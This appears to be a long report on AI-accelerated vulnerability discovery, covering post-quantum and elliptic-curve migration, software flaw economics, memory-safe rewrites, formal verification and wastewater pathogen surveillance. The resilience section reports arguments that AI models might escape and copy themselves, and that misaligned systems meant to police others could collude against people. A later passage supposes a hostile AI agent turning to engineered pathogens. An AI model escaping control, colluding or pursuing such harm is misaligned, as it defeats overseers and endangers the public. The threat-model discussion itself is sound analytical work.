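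Some of these machines run old versions of software whose developers maintain only newer ones. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), Chainguard reports that many of the flaws its AI-assisted search finds affect only old versions. The developers had already fixed these flaws in newer versions, sometimes years ago, without announcing that they were security flaws. Scanners that check for known flaws therefore don't warn owners about them. Chainguard has begun to publish patches for old versions, starting with about 50 flaws. This could help people who can't upgrade, though they still have to learn that the patches exist and install them.

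Isolating old equipment on an internal network is much quicker than replacing it. Sanabria notes that PHP is built into 12-year-old routers, storage boxes and many office devices, and he considers these low-risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them. This is a sensible way to decide what to patch first, but it is less reassuring if an agent has already got in through somebody's laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro has completed a simulated attack that starts inside a company network.

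Routers and the devices that give staff remote access can't be isolated in this way, because they have to connect to the outside. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes espionage groups that target them because they typically lack the monitoring software that companies put on ordinary computers. According to SecurityWeek's coverage of Verizon's 2025 edition, organisations fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws in such devices over the year. If a manufacturer has stopped supporting a home router, its owner may never hear about a flaw and has little reason to replace the router while the internet connection still works.

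## Replacing weakened cryptography

The owner of a machine can usually install a patch without coordinating with anyone else. Cryptography is harder to replace because it works between machines. When someone logs in to a bank, the browser and the bank's server agree on a secret key to scramble their traffic. The server then uses a digital signature to prove that it belongs to the bank. Only the holder of another secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. Phones also check signatures before installing software updates, and payment systems rely on them. If the bank switches to a new algorithm that the browser doesn't know, the two must fall back on the old one or fail to connect. Both ends therefore have to support the old and new algorithms until nearly everyone has changed.

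A new key exchange protects a connection as soon as both ends use it, but new signatures protect a browser only once it stops accepting the old ones. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026), the founder of Google's certificate service points out that anyone who can forge an old signature can still fool a browser that trusts both kinds. Replacing signatures is therefore not finished until the last old key is no longer trusted.

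### A nineteen-year schedule

Most key exchanges and signatures today use RSA or elliptic-curve algorithms, which a large quantum computer could break. The US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for replacements in December 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures.

Cryptographers spent much of those 7.7 years attacking the candidates. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke one called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, almost five years after its designers submitted it. SIKE might have become a standard if the competition had been shorter.

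NIST's draft timetable of November 2024 discourages the common 2,048-bit RSA keys after 2030 and rules out RSA and elliptic curves after 2035. The UK wants organisations to finish their most important migration work by 1 January 2031 and the rest by 2035. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto 2026) notes an earlier deadline of 1 January 2027 for US national security systems, though that deadline mainly concerns new purchases. The whole project takes 19 years from the call for proposals to the end of 2035, including more than 11 after the standards came out.

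By December 2026, 52 percent of Firefox connections used post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, according to TecStudio's *Firefox acelera criptografia mais forte após alerta da NSA* (2026). If the rest switch at the same rate, with half of the remainder switching every 26 months, coverage will reach 95 percent in early 2034. Large hosting companies can switch many sites at once and have mostly done so, which suggests that the remaining connections will switch more slowly.

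The 52 percent almost certainly refers to key exchange. Public websites can't yet get post-quantum certificates, the signed documents that prove a site's identity. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) projects that the first will become available early in 2027. One difficulty is that post-quantum signatures are larger. The smallest standard ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a signature on the common elliptic curve P-256.

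### How long SHA-1 took

SHA-1 is a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. A digital signature covers the fingerprint, so someone who can make two files with the same fingerprint can get the harmless one signed and use the signature on the other. In February 2005, the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues showed how to find such a pair in about 2⁶⁹ steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the expected 2⁸⁰.

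The main browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in the first half of 2017, twelve years after Wang's result. In February of that year, researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The web had therefore barely finished migrating when the attack became practical. NIST has given US federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1 altogether, almost 26 years after Wang's result.

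In 2004, Wang's team published pairs of different files that had the same hash under MD5, an older hash function. In 2012, researchers discovered Flame, spyware whose makers had used this weakness to forge a Microsoft signature. Flame could pass itself off as a Windows update because one forgotten part of Microsoft's certificate system still used MD5.

Replacing SHA-1 was also the easier job, because its successor had been a standard since 2002 and fitted into the same certificates. Operators now have more practice, and many certificates renew automatically. But setting a deadline doesn't ensure that a migration gets finished. The US government told its agencies to add signatures to the internet's address system (DNSSEC) by December 2009. Hurst notes that nearly seventeen years later, NIST's scans still find federal domains without these signatures.

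### What the AI models found

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a further post-quantum signature standard, and had improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected a system in use. The work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms.

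ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic reported that an AI model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in far fewer steps than cryptographers had thought possible. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that some of the main "post-quantum" schemes don't deserve the name, but adds that the algorithm appears to be impractical even on a quantum computer large enough to break RSA. The algorithm also doesn't help attackers with ordinary computers, so the two standards remain the best available replacement for weakened elliptic curves.

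Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a more urgent warning. It told the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

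Nobody has officially named the weakened algorithms, but outsiders had a likely answer within hours. The list of algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for covers P-256 and other elliptic curves of about that size but leaves out RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred from the list that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Garrett (2026) pointed out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in old systems but makes no such exception for P-256, even though NIST rates P-256 as stronger.

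Hurst was less convinced at first, because the NSA had already been recommending larger keys for years. He changed his mind when Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that sign websites' certificates, if they use P-256. Google runs the certificate authority with the most work to do, and it would hardly have taken on that work for a routine upgrade. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that Mozilla is also moving away from this kind of elliptic-curve cryptography.

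If these inferences are right, NIST's draft timetable put the risks in the wrong order by discouraging 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 but allowing P-256 until 2035.

### The reported request for a pause

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the US government since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

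Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing such research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to respond. But people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and she doubts mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her company sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her in their statement, also have an interest in continuing the research.

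Her point about containment is strong, because two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, and a pause at both would not stop a third from doing the same. Her argument is weaker for work that makes a known attack easier to carry out. Defenders need to know that P-256 is unsafe so that they can replace it before it is broken, but they gain much less from a finished method of breaking it, which somebody could steal. Pausing only the work that improves known attacks could lengthen the head start without hiding which algorithms need replacing.

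The secrecy also kept organizations such as hospitals and small banks from knowing that their migration had become urgent. If the talks began by the end of the summer, the companies knew of the problem at least ten weeks before the public warning. Some defenders, including Cloudflare, also learned of it early. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Cloudflare's chief executive confirmed that he had been briefed.

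The remaining length of the head start is uncertain. Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by four to seven months in hacking. If the same lag applied here from late September, an open-weight model could find these weaknesses between late January and late April 2027. It could take longer, because the lag is normally measured from a model's release and these models were unreleased. An attacker would also need computing power to exploit the weaknesses, and nobody has published how much that would cost.

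### Replacing it in an emergency

The planned schedules far exceed any of these estimates, but companies have now set some much shorter ones.

| Migration | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 in web certificates | First serious attack, 2005 | 2017 | 12 years |
| SHA-1 in US federal systems | First serious attack, 2005 | End of 2030 (planned) | 26 years |
| The UK's most important post-quantum work | Standards, August 2024 | January 2031 (planned) | 6.4 years |
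| All post-quantum work | Standards, August 2024 | End of 2035 (planned) | 11.4 years |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | December 2026 | First half of 2027 (planned) | Up to 7 months |
| P-256 certificate authorities in Chrome | 3 December 2026 | 15 March 2027 (planned) | 3.4 months |

A reasonable estimate is therefore that replacement takes six to seven years from a finished standard for the most important systems, and more than a decade for nearly everything. Because the standards already exist, about four years remain for the most important systems and about nine for nearly everything. A weakness in an algorithm with no standard replacement could add most of another eight years.

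Chrome's deadline is possible because a few organisations control the step that has to change. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) reports that about 23 percent of current web certificates depend on an authority with a P-256 key. Only eight of the 43 companies whose authorities Chrome trusts use such keys, and three of them account for nearly all the affected certificates. A single signing key at Google's authority accounts for 65 percent of them. Most websites will get a replacement certificate at their next automatic renewal, without their owners noticing.

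Certificate authorities have much less time than websites. A 90-day certificate issued after 15 December will still be in use on 15 March, so the authorities need to change their signing keys within two weeks of the announcement. Some can switch to larger keys they already have, but Google's authority has no larger elliptic-curve signing keys in place. Many technical teams also avoid changes at the end of the year for fear of outages. If a site misses the deadline, its visitors in Chrome will see a full-page warning.

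This emergency step also leaves most of the replacement work undone. The authorities may move to RSA or P-384, a larger elliptic curve, neither of which resists quantum computers, so they will have to migrate again. A better attack could also weaken P-384 before then. Chrome will continue to accept P-256 keys in websites' own certificates, and its rule doesn't cover the private authorities that companies run for their internal networks.

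Developers can upgrade key exchange faster and with less risk, because they can combine an old algorithm with ML-KEM. An attacker then has to break both, so a hidden flaw in the newer one doesn't expose the traffic. The NSA used to discourage such combinations but now allows them, which Valsorda reads as a sign of hurry. But no upgrade protects traffic that someone has already recorded. If a spy agency copied a hospital's encrypted traffic in 2025, it can decrypt it once an attack on the old key exchange becomes practical.

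Hardware is the hardest part to speed up. Many computers keep the key that proves their identity in a security chip, and Garrett notes that most such chips older than a couple of years support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. The RSA option is much slower. A company in a hurry could move its keys to ordinary storage and use a stronger algorithm, but an intruder could then copy them. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a chip costs at most some tens of thousands of dollars. Leaving the weak key in the chip is safer if breaking P-256 costs more than that, but nobody outside the companies and the government knows how much breaking it costs.

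Other devices check their updates with the old algorithm, which is built in, so an owner may have to replace the circuit board to change it. Hurst advises buyers to ask about this before signing a contract, because equipment bought today may still be running in twenty years.

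## Whether software hardening can ever be finished

Hardening software, which means making it more difficult to attack through patching, redesign or replacement, may never be finished. Replacing a weak cryptographic algorithm, by contrast, is complete, at least in theory, once nobody trusts the old keys.

On one view, software hardening can be finished, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and defenders who search first and cheaply can find and fix them all. Mozilla took this view in *The zero-days are numbered* in April 2026, after Mythos Preview had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Until recently, attackers had an advantage because they could spend months of expert effort on one flaw that no automated tool would find. They lose that advantage if a model can find whatever an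 expert can. Mozilla hadn't seen the model find a flaw that a top human researcher couldn't have found. It doesn't expect future models to discover new kinds of flaws that people can't understand, because people designed Firefox in modules that they can reason about.

On the other view, software never runs out of flaws to fix, because developers keep adding code with new flaws and stronger attackers find flaws that weaker attackers missed. Defenders then have to keep fixing flaws indefinitely, and a head start only lets them begin earlier.

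### A stock that refills

A short model shows what separates the two views. Let V be the number of flaws in a program that a given attacker could find. Developers add a new ones each month, and defenders remove each existing flaw at a monthly rate r. The stock changes by

dV/dt = a − rV,

so it settles at a/r and not at zero. If it starts at V₀, then after t months it is

V(t) = a/r + (V₀ − a/r) × e^(−rt).

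Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws:

| New flaws per month | Time to remove half the existing flaws | Left after 4.7 months | Left after 2 years | Left in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 months | 942 | 759 | 433 |
| 10 | 3 months | 366 | 47 | 43 |
| 2 | 3 months | 343 | 13 | 9 |

Within a head start of 4.7 months, like that of the first Glasswing partners, nearly all the benefit comes from removing old flaws faster. Writing better code barely matters in that time, but it determines how many flaws remain in the long run.

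V also rises when attackers get a better model, because flaws that were already in the code become findable. If this adds an average of g flaws a month, V settles at (a + g)/r. Mozilla in effect predicts that g will fall to zero once models can find every flaw. Even if that is right, V will only fall to a/r.

### An old dispute over OpenBSD

The dispute about whether flaws run out is more than twenty years old. In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether the effort spent on finding them did any good. Publishing a flaw with its patch leads to attacks on everyone who hasn't installed the patch, at a cost C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, at a cost C_priv, and then the public attacks happen anyway. If p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw independently,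 publishing reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the two costs are equal, disclosing a flaw is worthwhile only if p is above one half. But if there are so many flaws that searching hardly reduces their number, two people will rarely find the same one. Then p is close to zero, and a well-meaning person who finds a flaw should not disclose it.

Rescorla tested this on public records of vulnerabilities in four operating systems. The data were too noisy to show whether people kept finding flaws at a constant rate or at a slowly declining one. Even under assumptions that exaggerated any decline, half of the flaws in a program were still undiscovered after about 2.5 years.

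In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered with cleaner data from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over 7.5 years, to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already present in the May 1998 version, the first in the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The best-fitting model implied that people had found 68 percent of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 42. The decline was slow, since half of the known old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

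Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking, and Ozment and Schechter could not measure effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so a count of fixes partly measures how many people are working on them.

Longer records suggest that old vulnerabilities are running out, but that developers aren't introducing fewer new ones. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. They found that both became less vulnerable over time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

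AI has undermined Rescorla's advice to say nothing about flaws, because independent finders now often come across the same one, as they did with PHP2Shell. When OpenAI searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws it found (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel flaws*). Frequent rediscovery is bad for anyone who wants to keep a flaw secret while preparing a patch, but it also suggests that the pool of flaws current models can find is limited.

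### The flaw that waited 27 years

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Mythos Preview's best-known finds, a vulnerability that let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. The flaw was in a feature OpenBSD added in 1998, which lets a computer acknowledge the pieces of a transmission it has received so that the sender repeats only the missing ones.

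The system keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but didn't check the start, which was harmless by itself. A second mistake could make the system write to a list entry it had just deleted, but only if the start of the range was below one number and above a larger one, which should be impossible. However, the system stored these positions as 32-bit numbers, which wrap round to zero after reaching their maximum, and its comparison gave the wrong answer for positions about two billion apart. An attacker could choose a start far enough away that both conditions appeared to hold, which crashed the machine.

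The flaw survived Ozment and Schechter's study period and about twenty more years of review by developers known for their care. So a long decline in reports doesn't show that a program is nearly free of flaws, because the people searching may just have found most of the ones they are able to find.

The cost of the search supports Mozilla's side. A thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. If each run had a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, 1,000 runs would miss it 37 percent of the time, and 3,000 runs, for about $60,000, would miss it 5 percent of the time. An attacker who could afford only 100 runs would have about a 10 percent chance of finding it. Defenders who search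 first with a larger budget can therefore remove most of the flaws that a poorer attacker with the same model would find, though they have to do this for every program that matters, while the attacker can choose one.

### Scanning the same code again

If the stock is running out, repeated scans should find less each time. Firefox is the best place to look, because several models have searched it within a year:

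| Announced | Model | High-severity flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 180 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 |

The first figure comes from *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which reports 22 flaws of all severities from a two-week search. The last comes from *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (Free Press Journal, 2026), which describes the 81 flaws as previously unknown.

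The fall from 180 to 81, with a newer model, is consistent with depletion, but 81 is still a large number for a browser that Mozilla had been scanning for more than half a year. The 14 that Opus 4.6 found in March equalled almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. The searches differed in model, effort and the parts of the browser they covered, so their counts aren't directly comparable. A better test would run the same model on the same code after each round of fixes and record the age of the code containing each newly found flaw. Flaws in recent code would point to a high a, and flaws in old code to a high g.

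Mozilla's releases don't yet show an end to security fixes. Firefox 159, released in late October, fixed 167 security flaws found with OpenAI's tools, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, confirm that many recent releases have included more security fixes. They also warn against reading too much into the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Mozilla used to group the memory errors it found itself under a single entry and now publishes an entry for each, so its count would rise even if the number of flaws stayed the same.

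*AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comment claiming that 3 percent of all critical flaws ever recorded were found in a single month. The same caution applies here, because such a surge could reflect a backlog of old flaws being cleared or the start of a permanently higher rate of discovery.

Linux gives clearer evidence that each stronger model exposes more flaws to fix. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, describes one automated run that confirmed 948 flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. The run also generated a patch for each. It cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). With the same set-up, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had built working exploits for only 166 flaws, according to *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (InternetUA,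 2026). Defenders who had fixed everything GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit would still have had at least 782 flaws open to the next model.

A stronger model can also make a known flaw more dangerous. GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox bugs were more serious than people had thought. In an earlier test, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A team that fixes only what today's models can exploit therefore leaves flaws that stronger models could exploit later. This makes Mozilla's practice of fixing any serious memory error, without first checking whether it is exploitable, look better.

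Ecologists have a method for estimating what remains. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws with m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

Davi Ottenheimer's eight Firefox findings included two of Mythos Preview's 271, which gives an estimated total of 271 × 8 / 2, or about 1,080 flaws. This estimate is unreliable because it depends on only two matches, and some of the eight findings may not be real vulnerabilities. It also excludes flaws that neither search could find. The method would be much more useful with two large searches. On Linux, an overlap of a third suggests that other people had already found roughly a third of the flaws that OpenAI's model could find.

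### Keeping new flaws out

The cheapest way to lower a, the rate at which new flaws are added, is to search new code before anybody uses it. In May Mozilla planned to have its system scan each change as developers submit it. If scanning catches 90 percent of new flaws, the long-run stock in the example falls from 43 to about 4. Carlini and colleagues expect such scanning to give defenders the advantage eventually, because they can fix flaws before the code ships. The remaining tenth is still a problem, because only a stronger model will find the flaws that today's model misses.

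Changes to old code need the same scrutiny as new features. FFmpeg, a library that many services use to handle video, had contained a harmless mistake since 2003. In 2010 its developers reorganised the surrounding code, which turned the mistake into a vulnerability. The vulnerability remained for 16 years until Mythos Preview found it. Patches need scrutiny too, because in one large sample of open-source security patches, 7 percent failed to remove the flaw completely and nearly 5 percent harmed the software in some other way.

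AI could raise or lower the rate at which new software flaws are introduced. Anthropic expects models to produce new software with far fewer security flaws. But if AI doubles the amount of code that developers write, the number of flaws per line has to halve to keep that rate the same. Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-written programs could become too complex for people to understand, and that their flaws could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. This would undercut Mozilla's reason for thinking the defects can be found.

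A design change can remove many flaws at once. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's restricted process by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript builds its objects. Mozilla made these templates unchangeable by default instead of fixing each escape separately. When it later read the records of its AI searches, it saw many attempts to escape this way, all of which failed.

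### Memory-safe languages on Android

Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, are the largest kind of flaw that a redesign can remove. C and C++ allow these errors, while a memory-safe language such as Rust rules them out except in sections the programmer marks as unsafe.

Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages around 2019 and mostly left the old code as it was. Vander Stoep and Rebert (2024) report in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. By 2025 they were below 20 percent. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

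This worked even though most of the old code stayed in place, because flaws in code that nobody changes become rarer as people find and fix them. Google calculated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. In the model's terms, Google greatly reduced a for this kind of flaw, although developers kept adding some C and C++ code, and relied on r to reduce the flaws that remained. This is the best evidence that a large program can slow the treadmill for one kind of flaw, but Google's effort took about five years, far longer than any head start so far.

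Memory safety does not prevent other kinds of flaw. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, a small and informal count, attributes most of OpenBSD's security bugs to other causes. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent every memory error. Mythos Preview found one in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, although the program was written in a memory-safe language. Such a program has to handle raw memory to control the hardware, and the error was in one of its "unsafe" sections, where the language does not guarantee memory safety. The model could not turn the error into a working exploit.

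### Rewriting half a million lines in eleven days

In April, Mozilla wrote that it couldn't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code. Two projects have since made large rewrites look much more practical. Jarred Sumner describes the first in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language that protects less against memory errors than Rust does. Claude ported it to Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

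GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by Engineer's Codex in November 2026, one engineer did most of the work with a team's support. He said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two to do the job.

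Bun's pace was almost 49,000 lines a day. At that pace, a program the size of OpenBSD in 1998, about 10 million lines, would take nearly seven months, or less if several engineers worked on separate parts. That is close to the length of a head start, whereas Android's gradual approach took years.

These figures measure speed, so they don't show that either project improved security. To show that, the developers would have to compare vulnerabilities per line before and after the move, over long enough for people to find them. The rate could rise or fall. A faithful translation into Rust should remove many memory errors, but it copies mistakes in the program's logic, and the translator may have marked difficult parts as unsafe. The new code also lacks the years of use and repair that made Android's old code safer. A program that was already in a memory-safe language has much less to gain from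 the move.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification goes further than a safe language. Developers write a specification, an exact mathematical description of what a program should do, and prove that the code does nothing else. Klein and colleagues did this for a complete operating-system kernel in *seL4* (2009), and a computer checked every step of the proof. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, overrun its memory or depart from the specification in any other way, however capable the attacker is. For the properties a proof covers, both a and g are zero until somebody changes the code.

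The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools that later projects could reuse. At that rate, verifying 10 million lines would take more than 20,000 person-years. Every change to the code also means repairing the proof.

A proof about software holds only if its assumptions are true. Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, some low-level assembly code and the compiler, which translates C into machine code, were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler. In 2018, researchers showed that the hardware assumption can fail when they published Spectre, a set of attacks that extract secrets from a processor while the software runs exactly as written. The specification can also be wrong, and the proof doesn't cover the ordinary programs that run on the kernel.

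Verification may therefore be most useful for a small core that keeps the other parts of a system separate. In a US military research programme, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. They gave professional attackers full control of one ordinary part of its software, and the attackers could not reach the flight controls. A hospital could use the same design to separate an old scanner's software from patient records. It would not have to verify the scanner's software, and new flaws could keep appearing there without giving an attacker access to the rest of the network.

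### Resilience through exposure

If flaws never run out, defenders also need practice at coping with attacks, and a long protected head start could deprive them of it. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, who disagreed with him about how much warning the world will get. Narayanan thinks many safety measures make the world more fragile because they keep a danger away entirely. If they fail, they fail all at once, and nobody has built up an "immune system" against smaller versions of the danger. He argues that if weak models spread first, defences can grow along with the attackers. He would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, rather than let safety depend on that being difficult.

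The history of OpenSSL supports him. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw in this cryptography library exposed secrets on a large share of the world's web servers. By the end of 2016, the project's developers were making three times as many changes a month as before Heartbleed, had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and had made the code much simpler. Nobody had paid for this work before the emergency, although the flaw had been in the code for two years.

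Cotra replied that the argument depends on the assumption that defence will win if it can improve step by step. That assumption may fail if AI systems are powerful and misaligned, because the systems meant to keep others in check might join them against people. Cotra also doubted that the steps would be small. Companies might use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so the first system that outsiders encounter might already be very powerful. Narayanan considered this unlikely because he expects AI to learn much of what it needs from real-world use. But he agreed that outsiders should be able to see how companies use AI internally, and he accepted that a pause could be justified if there were strong evidence of danger and open models weren't competitive with frontier models.

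Events since then have partly supported each of them. Defenders have had plenty of exposure to weaker attackers, including the agents that broke into 395 organisations through their printer software. A head start of four to seven months doesn't prevent this exposure, because last year's models keep circulating while the newest is restricted. But a large jump between one model and the next makes the exposure less useful, and Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of the trend.

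The comparison with an immune system is also limited, because fixing one flaw gives no protection against the next. Practice at recovery does carry over, since a hospital that has restored its records from backups once can do so again after a different attack. Defenders can get some of this practice without real victims. Narayanan regretted that the US defence research agency, DARPA, never repeated its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems attacked one another and had to repair themselves within seconds. Defenders could hold such contests during a head start, using the restricted model as the attacker. They would learn how their systems fail before anyone else could exploit the weaknesses, although a contest is less likely than a real emergency to persuade a hospital's board to pay for repairs.

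## Building a global early warning for new pathogens

A hostile agent that can't get into well-defended networks might use a contagious pathogen instead, because it would spread from person to person on its own and nobody could switch it off. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm warns that AI may put engineered pathogens within reach of many more people. He cites an exam of 322 questions written by 57 expert virologists, on which recent frontier models outperformed the vast majority of experts. Making a virus is harder than answering exam questions and still takes a laboratory, but nobody knows how long that will remain an obstacle.

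An early warning system has to detect an unknown pathogen while few people have it. At present this mostly depends on doctors seeing patients whose illness they can't explain, so a pathogen with a long incubation period could infect a great many people before any of them felt ill. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* is mainly about such "stealth" pathogens. The group, part of the non-profit SecureBio, wants to detect one and recognise it as a major threat at least once, anywhere, because laboratories everywhere can then test for it.

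Most of this work doesn't need a frontier model, so it can begin before the head start. It is also useful even if no attack comes, because the same samples show where measles or influenza is spreading.

### Testing for one virus or reading everything

Most laboratories test sewage with PCR, which copies a specific stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure, so someone has to choose which pathogen to look for in advance. According to *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026), PCR-based methods are the fastest and most sensitive, but they can't find anything unexpected.

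Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. It costs more than testing for a specific pathogen and typically takes at least several days. Hybrid capture is a compromise in which a laboratory uses probes to pull out genetic material from a long list of known viruses before reading it. The probes may also catch a new virus if it resembles one on the list.

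The biggest practical difference is in what goes undetected. During the 2026 football World Cup, the company Biobot ran a metagenomic programme on US sewage. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that, at the time, routine testing was largely missing one of the largest foodborne outbreaks in US history. Biobot sells wastewater analysis, so it has an interest in showing such gaps.

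PCR becomes useful again once a new pathogen has been discovered. According to SecureBio (2026), it is the fastest way for laboratories to expand testing for a particular virus. SecureBio is trying to shorten the time between identifying a new threat and having a reliable PCR test for it.

### From the sewage plant to the alarm

Wastewater samples usually come from treatment plants, where a machine or a worker collects small amounts of untreated sewage over 24 hours and mixes them. One sample can represent a million people, including those who never see a doctor.

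Most of the genetic material in wastewater comes from bacteria, and some from human cells. Laboratory staff therefore concentrate the viruses and remove as much of the rest as they can. A sequencing machine then reads short fragments of what is left. Justen, Rushford and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* that CASPER, a network of US laboratories that includes SecureBio, reads about a billion pairs of fragments per sample.

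Software compares each fragment with databases of known organisms, which makes known viruses easy to recognise. To find a new virus, analysts look for a partial resemblance to a known family, or for sequences absent from months of earlier samples. Grimm imagines a model that predicts the shape of the protein a strange fragment encodes and finds that the protein resembles the one influenza uses to enter cells. To find engineered viruses, analysts can look for fragments that join genetic material from sources that don't normally occur together.

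People then have to check what the software flags. As SecureBio sequenced more samples, it risked flagging more fragments than its reviewers could handle. It now gives the fragments to frontier models first, along with a search tool and written criteria, which has cut the reviewers' work by about 80 percent.

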